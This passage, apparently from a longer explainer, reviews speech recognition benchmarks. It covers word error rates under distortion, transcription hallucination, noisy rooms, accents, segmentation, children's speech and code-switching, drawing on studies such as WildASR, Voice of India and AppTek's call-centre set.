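Boson AI, the company that makes the Higgs Audio models, built a benchmark called WildASR that applies these distortions one at a time. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, started with real recordings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some were read sentences from FLEURS and others were spontaneous conversations from the data company MagicData. They then made distorted copies with the same words:

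- reverberation with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds
- a simulated microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away
- telephone coding with G.711 or GSM
- clipping that flattens the top 40% of amplitude values
- three or five bursts of noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds

The team tested seven systems, none of them Boson's. Some of the seven, including Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1, now have successors. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech was still intelligible.

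The table shows the results for English. The means are from Tay and colleagues, and the medians come from their results for single systems.

| Distortion | Conversation, mean WER (%) | Read speech, mean WER (%) | Read speech, median WER (%) | Read speech, worst system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 (Nova 2) |
| Reverberation | 31.9 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.0 (Nova 2) |
| Distant microphone | 26.0 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 71.0 (Nova 2) |
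| Telephone, G.711 | 20.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 48.3 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Telephone, GSM | 22.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Noise between words | 87.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 (Scribe V1) |
| Clipping | 30.6 | 15.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 (Nova 2) |

The bursts of noise add at most two seconds to a recording, but they raise the mean WER from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversations and only from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences. With the same bursts, the mean character error rate on conversations reaches 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean, but 24.9% in Chinese.

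In 21 of the 24 combinations of four languages and six distortions, the error rate rises by more points on conversation than on read speech. The three exceptions are all in English, and a single system accounts for each. The mean for read speech with a distant microphone is 15.8% with Nova 2 and 6.6% without it. The other six systems range from 5.1% to 8.9%, so 15.8% is not typical of them.

Conversation also starts from a higher error rate, which explains part of its larger increase. Reverberation multiplies the errors by 1.6 on English conversations and by 2.3 on read English. In Japanese, the factors are 2.3 for conversations and 3.0 for read speech. To estimate how an echoing room will affect its calls, a company would probably do better to multiply its current error rate than to add the points lost on a benchmark of read speech.

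The means for conversations with bursts of noise need as much caution as those for read speech, because one system can raise them sharply. If six systems had a WER of 30% in English, the seventh would need 433% to bring the mean to 87.6%, and a system that gets stuck repeating a phrase can reach that. But stronger systems also made many errors. Gemini 3 Pro's average error rate in the four languages was 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversations with the bursts.

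Telephone coding raises error rates only slightly in English. Six of the seven systems average a 4.2% error rate on read speech with G.711, compared with 3.8% without it, and the mean on conversations rises by 0.6 points. The narrow frequency range of a phone line is therefore unlikely to explain much of the high error rates on English call-centre recordings, where the conversational speech is a greater difficulty. GSM can raise error rates far more. On Korean conversations it raises the mean from 19.5% to 47.6%, though here too one or two systems may be responsible.

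The ranking of the systems changes with the type of distortion, so a buyer learns little from a general claim that a system is "robust to noise". GPT-4o Transcribe ties for first place on clean read English but comes fifth on speech that is clipped or recorded with a distant microphone. Scribe V1 has the lowest WER on clipped speech and the highest on speech with bursts of noise.

Averages over recordings can mislead, just as averages over systems can. When Tay and colleagues increased reverberation in steps, Qwen2-Audio's overall WER rose gradually, but its 90th percentile, the error rate that one recording in ten exceeds, rose faster. They suggest setting the limit for use at the level of distortion where the 90th percentile starts to rise steeply.

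### Text that nobody said

Error rates far above 100% usually come from hallucination, where a system outputs fluent text that nobody said. One WildASR recording stops after the words "so Putin took the". A system added 16 words to complete the sentence, for a WER of 400%. Another recording, distorted by clipping, contains only "ah yeah", which a system transcribed as "I'm with breast".

Speech recognition systems can invent words in silence or noise because the decoder relies on the text so far as well as on the audio. Clear audio rules out most of the likely continuations, but silence and noise rule out very few, so the decoder produces whatever text usually comes next. Each invented word then becomes context for the word after it, and the system can produce a whole sentence or repeat a phrase many times.

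A speech recognition model can learn from its training data to produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) points out that nobody checked Whisper's training data by hand, so silence, noise or music may have been paired with unrelated text, and Whisper could have learned from these pairs. Other models also produce text for audio without speech. On two such clips in *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark of audio understanding, one model output "Thank you" and another "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found no speech in either.

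WER cannot measure hallucination on clips without speech, because it divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. Researchers instead measure the share of these clips for which a system outputs anything. *AURA* (2026) uses two versions of this hallucination rate. One counts any output, even a lone full stop, and the other counts only text that remains after normalisation. On recordings that do contain speech, WER counts invented words as errors but does not distinguish them from ordinary recognition errors.

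Published estimates of how often Whisper writes words when there is no speech vary widely. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper models on 4,421 real clips in which a voice activity detector, a program that locates speech, had found none. All of OpenAI's models wrote words for every clip. An adapted version called Malaysian-turbo-v3 did so for only 8.5%, so further training can prevent most of these errors. An earlier experiment by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large v3. The two experiments used different clips and may have used different settings, since Whisper has internal filters that can suppress output when they detect no speech.

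These rates are for audio with nothing to transcribe, whereas ordinary recordings contain mostly speech. The same paper cites Koenecke and colleagues, who found that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented content, with more in recordings that had long pauses. Roughly 38% of these hallucinations were potentially harmful or misleading. In *HALAS* (2026), human annotators checked several modern systems' transcripts of difficult audio and found hallucinations in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances, depending on the system. Endless repetition was much rarer, at 1.1% on average.

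Public benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because their makers have usually cut out the silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes a search of several speech collections for clips that made Whisper large v3 invent text. Only 0.41% of GigaSpeech clips did, fewer than expected from a collection that includes podcasts and YouTube videos, because the clips begin and end with speech. A company that feeds whole phone calls to a recogniser, including the time on hold, gives it many more chances to invent text.

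A model can rank high on a leaderboard and still transcribe noise as speech. Cohere (2026), whose model led the Open ASR Leaderboard in March, warns on the model's page that it is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds". The company recommends placing a noise gate or voice activity detector in front of it. This usually helps, but a detector that is too strict also removes quiet speech. Tests therefore need to count missed utterances as well as invented ones, since a system that produced no text would have a perfect hallucination rate.

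Deleting stock phrases afterwards is less reliable. On the 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of large v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase from a list of common hallucinations. But about a fifth of the outputs for clips with speech also matched the list, and the text alone doesn't show whether somebody actually said a phrase such as "thank you".

### Eleven noisy places

Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* tests speech recognition in noise with recordings from real places. To prepare the model, the researchers mixed about 110,000 hours of fairly clean speech with recorded noise, at an average SNR of 10 dB, and added noise to 30% of the speech during training. They also inserted silence into some recordings before adding the noise, so that the model would learn to output no text when there was only noise.

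| Place | Without noise training (%) | With noise training (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 14.27 | 8.81 | 38% |
| Dinner | 14.02 | 9.88 | 30% |
| Office | 15.02 | 11.58 | 23% |
| Park | 13.67 | 11.88 | 13% |
| Street | 12.05 | 10.58 | 12% |
| Shop | 12.22 | 11.48 | 6% |
| Subway | 14.11 | 13.31 | 6% |
| Meeting | 6.45 | 6.27 | 3% |
| Outdoors | 10.12 | 9.85 | 3% |
| Canteen | 20.67 | 20.34 | 2% |
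| Pedestrian street | 13.89 | 13.87 | 0% |
| Average | 13.32 | 11.58 | 13% |

A final stage of training, which penalised hallucinated text among other things, brought the average down to 11.45%. Supermarkets, dinners and offices account for about 70% of the improvement from noise training, and the researchers attribute the large gains at dinners and in supermarkets to fewer hallucinations. Canteens remained the hardest place and hardly improved. This may be because much of the noise in a canteen is other people talking, so a recogniser has to distinguish the speaker from other voices, not just from non-speech noise, but the report does not test that explanation.

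The environment labels are a poor guide to acoustics. Office recordings started with a higher error rate than street recordings, and more than twice that of meetings, although offices are usually quieter than streets. The recordings may differ in the distance to the microphone, the speakers or the subject. The far-field label is similarly unreliable, since Fun-ASR did better on Alibaba's private far-field set than on the general in-house set, even though the report lists far-field audio among the things the release does not support. The noise test also compares only versions of Alibaba's own model, so it cannot show whether a competitor's model would do better on the canteen recordings.

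### The far-field leaderboard

Treble Technologies, which sells software that simulates room acoustics, launched a public far-field leaderboard with Hugging Face in June 2026. Saini and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Treble, describe how they made its recordings. Fifteen people read English sentences in a room without echoes, and the team kept 889 clean utterances. Treble's software then placed these voices in 14 simulated furnished rooms with up to two other sources of noise. The sentences and voices are the same in every condition, so a change in WER comes from the acoustics.

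The table gives the results for the 15 leading systems in the four conditions that determine the ranking.

| Condition | SNR | Mean WER (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the microphone, no echo | – | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| In a room, little noise | 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| In a room, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| In a room, loud noise | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

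Even a small amount of such speech raises the average WER. If a fifth of the words in a company's recordings were spoken in a room with moderate noise and the rest resembled the near-microphone condition, the typical system's WER would rise from 4.4% to 0.8 × 4.4% + 0.2 × 20.5% = 7.6%. Walking around while speaking adds only another 1.3 to 2.7 points on average.

Systems whose error rates are within 1.6 points of each other near the microphone are 28.6 points apart in loud noise. Because the leaderboard ranks systems by their unweighted average across the four conditions, the noisiest condition largely determines the order. Saini and colleagues report that compressed models, such as the distilled versions of Whisper and the smallest versions of NVIDIA's Canary, keep up with the others on clean speech but fall furthest behind in loud noise. Large models built on an LLM lose less accuracy.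 The smallest Whisper models have error rates below 10% on clean speech but reach 117% and 137% in loud noise because they output repeated phrases and invented sentences.

The far-field ranking also lacks some of the strongest systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Treble keeps the test audio private, which makes contamination much less likely but rules out commercial systems that run only on their owners' servers. A buyer therefore cannot use the ranking to compare an open model with, for example, ElevenLabs Scribe v2.

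A model that leads a public leaderboard can lose more accuracy on difficult audio than lower-ranked models do. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applied 114 distortions to audiobooks and TED talks and added real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. It measured how far each model's WER rose above its WER on clean speech, giving less weight to increases under heavier distortion. On this measure, Whisper large v2 came first, although it was tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard, and NVIDIA's Canary 1B, which then led the leaderboard, came fifth.

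Canary did badly on speech with altered speed or pitch, distortions that matter for edited videos but hardly for phone calls. When only background noise, room acoustics, meetings and dinner parties are counted, Whisper still comes first and Canary moves up to fourth among the same five models. For a maker of smart speakers, the important weakness is Canary's sensitivity to echo. Room acoustics raised its weighted error score by 15.3 points, compared with 4.5 for Whisper. Added environmental noise raised the scores by similar amounts, 4.4 points for Canary and 3.1 for Whisper. These scores measure only the rise in errors and leave out Canary's two-point lead on clean speech, so Whisper does not necessarily make fewer errors in every noisy recording.

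### Simulated noise and real rooms

Simulation can isolate the effect of one distortion by keeping everything else the same, which field recordings cannot do. It is useful only if the simulated sound resembles real sound. Saini and colleagues checked this in one office, with three different wall treatments, by comparing simulated reverberation with measurements from the same positions. The 15 leading systems averaged 27.7% WER with the simulation and 29.0% with the measurements. The average difference for a single system was 1.7 points, although it reached 12.7 for some fragile systems. This is good evidence that the software can reproduce that office's acoustics, but Treble has an obvious interest in the result and has not yet repeated the test in other buildings. WildASR uses a simpler simulation that traces reflections but omits how sound bends around objects.

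In a noisy place, people speak louder, raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels, usually without noticing. This is called the Lombard effect. Adding canteen noise to a sentence read in a quiet room does not reproduce it, so the simulated recording may be too hard to recognise, because a real speaker would have spoken louder, or too easy, because the voice is not strained. People in real rooms also turn away from the microphone and interrupt each other.

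*Speech Robust Bench* suggests that simulated room effects can leave out much of what makes real conversations hard to recognize. Adding simulated room effects to read speech and talks raised Whisper large v2's weighted score by 4.5 points. Real meetings and dinner parties raised it by 40.9 points with distant microphones and by 34.9 points with microphones close to the speakers. The weighting understates the harm from the distant recordings, so the gap between these two figures is not an exact measure of the effect of distance. Still, most of the difficulty came from the way people talk at meetings and dinner parties rather than from microphone distance.

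Building a simulated test from a public benchmark creates another risk. In tests by Lebryk and colleagues, Cohere's model repeated VoxPopuli's transcript errors even with added noise. Treble avoided that risk by recording new speech. Such a simulated test is a reasonable guide for choosing between two systems for a meeting room, but it cannot predict the error rate a company will see there, because the company's staff will not be reading prepared sentences one at a time.

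## Accents, spontaneous talk and long recordings

People who read a sentence aloud know how it ends before they begin, so they pause in sensible places and pronounce most words in full. In conversation, people plan as they speak, so they hesitate, repeat themselves and drop sentences halfway ("could you send, no wait, is it the blue one"). They also talk over each other and run common words together, so that "did you eat" sounds something like "jeet".

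When a sentence breaks off, the surrounding words help a decoder less, and a very short turn gives it hardly any context. A model learns how words sound from its training recordings, so it does worse on accents whose pronunciations are rare in them.

Even without added distortion, the seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested made almost five times as many errors on English conversation as on read sentences. On English YouTube utterances of fewer than six words, their error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. The YouTube recordings differ from the others in more than length, so comparing short and long turns from the same conversations is more informative, and a large set of Indian phone conversations makes this possible.

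### Phone conversations in 15 Indian languages

The *Voice of India* benchmark by Bhogale and colleagues contains 536 hours of unscripted conversation from 36,691 people. Paid volunteers talked in pairs about everyday topics over the internet, often on cheap smartphones. Software cut the calls into 306,230 utterances averaging about six seconds each. The scoring accepts several valid spellings of a word.

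The table shows the WER of seven of the 14 systems in five of the 15 languages.

| System | Hindi (%) | Bengali (%) | Tamil (%) | Malayalam (%) | Bhojpuri (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 18.4 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8 | 9.1 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
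| Indic Conformer | 8.2 | 10.7 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 35.4 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 19.3 | 103.8 | 57.4 | 107.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 44.9 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 49.0 |

Sarvam's model has the lowest error rate in 12 of the 15 languages, but its error rate still exceeds 20% in Bhojpuri and Maithili. A good result in Hindi is a poor predictor of results in the other languages. For example, Amazon's system is within two points of the leader in Hindi but makes twice as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro in Bhojpuri.

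Bhogale and colleagues also mapped the average WER of four models by district. It ranges from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Malayalam-speaking Kerala. Much of this range reflects differences between languages, not accents within one language. Some district figures must also come from very few people, since the Bhojpuri recordings cover 390 speakers in 99 districts, about four per district. Results for migrants are better evidence of a regional effect. Error rates are 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, while the six strongest systems have error rates of 17% to 33% on Chhattisgarhi as a whole.

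Short turns and poor sound both raise error rates considerably:

| System | Comparison | Easier speech (%) | Harder speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | Over 5 seconds or under 2 seconds | 10.45 | 18.74 |
| Microsoft Speech-to-Text | Over 5 seconds or under 2 seconds | 10.90 | 18.59 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Best or worst quarter by audio quality | 15.31 | 25.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Best or worst quarter by audio quality | 13.42 | 23.44 |

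Speed matters less. Indic Conformer's WER was 24.75% at a moderate pace and about 27.5% for both slow and very fast speech.

The worst quarter of the test recordings is not as bad as the worst real calls, because the team first used a program to estimate how good the speech sounds to a listener and removed low-scoring recordings. It also discarded very short and very long segments. This filtering may make the test set easier than real calls, but the team also favoured utterances with rare words, which probably raised the error rates.

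Bhogale and colleagues compared six systems on the conversations in *Voice of India* and the read sentences in FLEURS. The systems ranked differently on the two sets, and those with low error rates on FLEURS often did much worse on *Voice of India*, especially in languages where each word carries a lot of grammatical information. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to a public test. Overfitting may contribute, but reading and conversation differ so much that the ranking could change even if no developer had seen FLEURS.

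Most of the researchers work at Josh Talks, the company that recruited the speakers through its own online platform and controls access to the private recordings. Outsiders can examine only an open subset. The transcripts may also favor Indic Conformer, one of the systems in the test. Software drafted the transcripts before people checked and corrected them, and Indic Conformer produced the drafts for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. It has a lower error rate than Gemini 3 Pro in those four languages and in none of the other 11. Indic Conformer may simply be good at them, but checkers who are unsure of a word may also leave the draft as it is. Six rounds of checking would reduce this advantage but might not remove it.

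### The same accent in different recordings

Accents are easier to compare within English, because the language stays the same. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) presents 128.6 hours of speech from 156 people, covering 14 accents. AppTek, a speech technology company, had them role-play 873 calls between agents and customers about subjects such as banking and travel, with an agreed scenario but no script. The company then tested 12 open models, none of them its own, on the recordings. It has published them, so developers may train future models on this speech.

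Averaged over the 12 models, the WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 7.1% for General American. It was about twice as high for Scottish (14.1%), Chinese (14.6%) and Singaporean (14.8%) speakers. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, ranged from 4.7% to 11.1% depending on the accent. It had the lowest WER for every accent except Indian, where Microsoft's Phi-4 led with 9.4%.

A model that makes fewer errors on average can still perform less evenly across accents. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 makes fewer errors overall than Canary 1B v2, but it makes 2.5 times as many errors on the hardest accent as on the easiest, compared with 2.3 times for Canary.

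Each accent in these figures has only 10 to 16 speakers, who mostly recorded at home on their own laptops and phones. The British group's average of 11.7% is nearly twice the Australian group's, which is hard to explain by a shortage of British English in training data. Individual voices and recording conditions probably account for some of the difference.

GigaSpeechBench, the collection of YouTube speech built by Tu and colleagues, includes four of the same accents, with ten hours of each. The table compares two models on both sets.

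| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, calls (%) | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, YouTube (%) | Whisper large v3, calls (%) | Whisper large v3, YouTube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 10.3 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Singaporean | 10.9 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 10.3 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| Scottish | 11.1 | 24.3 | 17.3 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-ASR has similar error rates for all four accents on the calls, but on YouTube it makes more than three times as many errors with Scottish speakers as with Indian speakers. A benchmark figure for "Scottish English" is therefore a poor predictor of how well a system will transcribe a company's Scottish customers, unless the benchmark's recordings are similar to the company's.

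Accent can greatly affect error rates even when people read clearly. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) tested two models on clean recordings of non-native speakers reading English. One model's word error rate ranged from 2.4% for native Hindi speakers to 18.1% for native Vietnamese speakers. In WildASR, by contrast, the seven systems Tay and colleagues tested had error rates of only 2.2% to 6.8% on short clips of English with non-native accents. On regional accents of Mandarin, six of the seven had error rates of 37.9% to 62.5%, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio had 7.5%. Tay and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio's training data covered more kinds of Chinese.

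### Who cuts the recording

Many recognisers accept only a short stretch of audio at a time, so a program called a segmenter has to cut a ten-minute call into pieces. Most public benchmarks avoid this step because people have already cut the audio between utterances and left out the silence. A segmenter in a product has to work without a transcript. If it cuts through a word, the recogniser may get both halves wrong, and if it misses a quiet "yes", that word is lost. If it keeps long silences, the recogniser may output words that nobody said.

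AppTek's recordings contain a lot of silence. Each speaker has a separate channel, so the agent's channel is almost silent while the customer talks. The calls average 10.4 minutes and total about 303 hours of audio over both channels, but only 128.6 of those hours contain speech.

Beck and colleagues ran the same models on recordings split by hand, split by the free segmenter Silero, and split into pieces of a fixed length. The table gives the WER averaged over the 14 accents.

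| Model | Cut by people (%) | Silero (%) | Every 30 seconds (%) | Every 60 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Whisper large v3 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 42.9 | – |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 19.7 |

Whisper is slightly ahead of Granite when people cut the recordings, but it makes three times as many errors when the recordings are cut every 30 seconds. Beck and colleagues do not break the errors down by type, but the most likely reason is Whisper's tendency to output text during silence. The choice of segmentation program also matters. Whisper's WER was 18.9% with AppTek's own program and 15.0% with Silero, although AppTek's worked at least as well as Silero for every model outside the Whisper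 family.

Hand-made cuts therefore make systems that cope badly with silence or long input look better, and they hide differences between models. Phi-4 is only 0.4 points behind Parakeet v3 on the hand-cut recordings, but 6.7 points behind with 60-second pieces. Qwen3-ASR does better with longer pieces than with the hand-made ones, probably because it can use more context. An older version of Parakeet also did slightly better on whole calls, with an error rate of 8.8% compared to 9.2%.

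Segmentation explains only part of the difference between these results and the public ranking. Nine of the 12 models also appear in the short English results that Srivastav and colleagues published in March. Even when AppTek's recordings are cut by hand, the rank correlation between the nine models' order on them and their order in the March results is only 0.49. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 8B and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B both had an error rate of 5.76% on the leaderboard, but 10.5% and 7.9% respectively on the calls. The smaller Granite model fell from fourth of the nine to last.

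The Open ASR Leaderboard's ranking for long recordings also differs from its better-known ranking for short clips. Cohere's model leads on short clips but trails four commercial systems on long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues say this may be due to how the audio is cut and to the greater number of hesitations in long recordings. The long recordings also include 159 hours of interviews with no counterpart in the short ranking, so length alone may not explain the difference.

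### Forty systems on accents, emotion and conversation

Hume AI's RW-Voice-EQ Bench is a more direct check on the public leaderboard, because it uses the same normaliser and scoring method on private recordings. Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 systems on four sets of English speech:

- accented speech: 230 clips with 23 accents, about an hour in all
- emotional speech: 620 clips, about 50 minutes
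- speech over noise or music: 460 clips, about 40 minutes
- conversations between two people: 14,142 clips, 15.4 hours

The first three sets come from online videos. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four error rates, so 40 minutes of noise and music count as much as 15 hours of conversation.

Scribe v2 came first with 6.72%, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was next among the leading open models with 7.43%. In March, Qwen3-ASR had been slightly ahead of Scribe on the public leaderboard, with 5.76% to 5.83%. Cohere's model, the public leader, reached the top ten but finished behind both. The ranking changed mostly among systems whose public scores were nearly equal.

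The rise in errors is smaller than Hume AI's publicity suggests. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the company warns that traditional benchmarks increasingly overestimate real-world performance, and offers developers private evaluations. But Scribe's average error rate is only 15% higher than on the public leaderboard, and Qwen3-ASR's is 29% higher. On Alibaba's private sets, the median system made 2.4 times as many errors as on open ones.

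Some conditions produce much higher error rates than the average. The top ten systems had error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English accents and 6.6% to 13.0% on varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English. Their error rates were also 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points higher on happy or excited speech than on angry or frightened speech. Ayllon and colleagues think training data contains too little laughter and excitement. Music caused few errors (2.6% to 4.0%), but noise caused many more (12.5% to 19.5%), possibly because much of it was other people talking.

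On conversation, Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate at 6.45%, ahead of Google's Chirp 3 (7.05%) and Scribe (7.32%). This is lower than Qwen3-ASR's average over all four sets, so conversation is not necessarily the hardest condition. However, the clips average only four seconds and come from a studio-like setup with a separate channel for each speaker. A system that had to split the same conversations into clips itself might do worse.

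Ayllon and colleagues argue that models with a built-in language model do especially well on conversation because they can use context to handle hesitations and corrections. AppTek's results make this doubtful as a general rule. The Granite models and Phi-4 also contain language models, but all of them did worse on the hand-cut calls than Parakeet v3, which has no built-in language model.

The accent results also conflict with other evidence. Scribe led on Hume's accented speech, but Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate was 4 to 12 points lower than Scribe's on all six English accents in GigaSpeechBench. Employees of Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-ASR, helped to build GigaSpeechBench, while Hume has no recogniser in its own comparison. But Hume's test has only ten clips per accent. A buyer with many Filipino or Scottish customers would need to test both systems on recordings of those customers to choose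 between them.

### Older adults and children

Labels for age can be as misleading as labels for accent. Whisper large v3 has a WER of 0.2% on older English speakers in WildASR and 16.7% on those in GigaSpeechBench. WildASR uses clips of about six seconds from people aged 50 and over, some of whom would not sound old, while GigaSpeechBench uses spontaneous speech from YouTube. On children's English, Whisper's WER is almost the same in both, at 21.7% and 21.2%. Children's speech seems to be hard to recognise in either kind of recording.

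Children have higher voices than adults, and young ones often change or drop sounds, saying "tup" for "cup" or "nana" for "banana". Synthetic voices do not reproduce these features well. When Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser say the children's sentences in a childlike voice, Whisper's WER fell from 21.7% to 3.7%. The words were therefore easy to recognise, and a company that tested its product on synthetic children's voices would badly underestimate its errors on real children's speech.

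In early 2026, DrivenData ran a competition that tried to close the gap with training data. It collected more than 515 hours of transcribed child speech with support from the Gates Foundation. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that the best entry reached a WER of 19.4%, less than half that of Whisper or KidWhisper, a version of Whisper trained on some child speech. All three winners had trained Qwen3-ASR 1.7B further. The best solutions cost an estimated $50 to $250 in computing.

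Better data was not the only reason for the improvement, because the winners also started from a newer model than Whisper. Kotaro Watanabe, who came first, published scores that help to separate the two:

| Model | All children (%) | Noisy classrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, no extra training | 32.0 | 56.8 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, trained on child speech | 23.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, trained on child speech | 19.8 | 49.7 |

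Training Parakeet on child speech removed 27% of its errors overall but only about 1% in noisy classrooms. Some of the overall gain may come from learning the competition's transcription rules, which required the words a child meant to say, without the hesitations. The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* cites two earlier studies in which training on child speech removed 20% and 70% of the errors.

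DrivenData later retrained the winning approach on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. According to DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, the resulting model has a WER of 5% for children aged 12 and over, about as low as leading systems' error rates on adult benchmarks. The rate is 10% at ages 8 to 11, 11% at ages 5 to 7 and 31% at ages 3 and 4. Training on children's speech therefore closed most of the gap with adult speech for school-age children, but not for the youngest.

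These figures apply to children like those in DrivenData's collection, and performance can drop on new recordings. ZFTurbo reports in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* that one competition entry had a WER of 10.05% on its developer's held-out data and 20.37% on the organisers' private test. A company that trains a model on its own customers' speech could likewise overestimate the model's accuracy if it tests on recordings too similar to the training data.

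## Speech that mixes languages

Many bilingual people change languages during a conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Some switch between sentences, as in "The report is finished. Te lo mando mañana" (I'll send it to you tomorrow). Others switch within a sentence. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) gives the example of a Saudi manager who says "The deadline is tomorrow, we need to ship the update" in Arabic, except for the English words "deadline", "ship" and "update". The researchers work at Perle AI, which has deployed Arabic speech recognition for companies in the Gulf, and report that sentences like this are the most common kind in customer support calls there.

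### How recognisers fail

Most recognisers are designed for one language per recording. They identify the language first and then transcribe in that language, so a wrong or incomplete guess affects the rest of the transcript. Microsoft's Azure service can identify the language again at the start of each segment, but according to its documentation, it does not support switching languages within a sentence.

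Some models translate when they should transcribe. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper large v3 Turbo on mixed-language requests to company help desks, letting the model detect the language. It often translated the requests into English, and its WER reached 149% on Mandarin mixed with English. A smaller Whisper model translated in the other direction on a recording from *CS-Dialogue* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The Mandarin speaker lists his favourite sports in English, and the model writes "football", "table tennis" and "swimming" in Chinese. Alibaba tried to prevent this in Fun-ASR by giving the model the lowest possible reward in training whenever its output was in the wrong language.

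Other models recognise a foreign word but write it in the wrong script. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) shows three of four systems writing "Yale University" in Ethiopic letters in a mostly Amharic sentence. The scorer counts this as an error unless it accepts both spellings.

Dropped words are harder to notice. In a Swahili recording about building work, Meta's Omnilingual model leaves out "plaster work" every time the speaker says it. The output is still a fluent Swahili sentence, and the missing words are a small part of the 33 in the reference, even though they name the speaker's topic.

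### Why most open benchmarks miss this

Common Voice, FLEURS and the Open ASR Leaderboard all test one language at a time, so a model can score well in both Korean and English without being tested on a sentence that contains both.

Preparing a collection of real calls for a benchmark can remove its mixed speech. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition*, Abo Obaidah, Za'ter and colleagues (2024) transcribed 132 hours of Arabic customer calls and named switching into English as one of the difficulties. But they allowed only Arabic characters in the transcripts and used automatic language detection to confirm that every file was in Arabic. Any English word that remained after this check would appear in Arabic letters, so a system that wrote it in English would be marked wrong.

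Another obstacle is that transcribed mixed speech is rare and expensive to collect, according to *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026). Existing collections may also contain less of it than their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues counted 58% of SEAME and 67% of ASCEND, two well-known sets of Mandarin–English conversation, as being in a single language.

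### Mixed error rate

Neither WER nor CER suits a sentence that is partly Chinese and partly English. Researchers therefore use the mixed error rate (MER), which counts each Chinese character and each English word as one unit:

MER = (S + D + I) / (Chinese characters + English words)

Suppose the reference is "我们明天 launch 新产品" (we launch the new product tomorrow). It has seven characters and one English word, or eight units.

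| Output | What went wrong | Errors | MER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 我们明天 lunch 新产品 | Misheard "launch" | 1 substitution | 12.5% |
| 我们明天新产品 | Dropped "launch" | 1 deletion | 12.5% |
| 我们明天发布新产品 | Translated "launch" | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 25% |

The translation keeps the meaning but counts as twice as many errors as "lunch", because the Chinese word for "launch" has two characters. All three outputs get the only English word wrong, yet the MER stays low because most of the units are Chinese. Some researchers also report an error rate for just the words where the language changes.

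### Artificial training data

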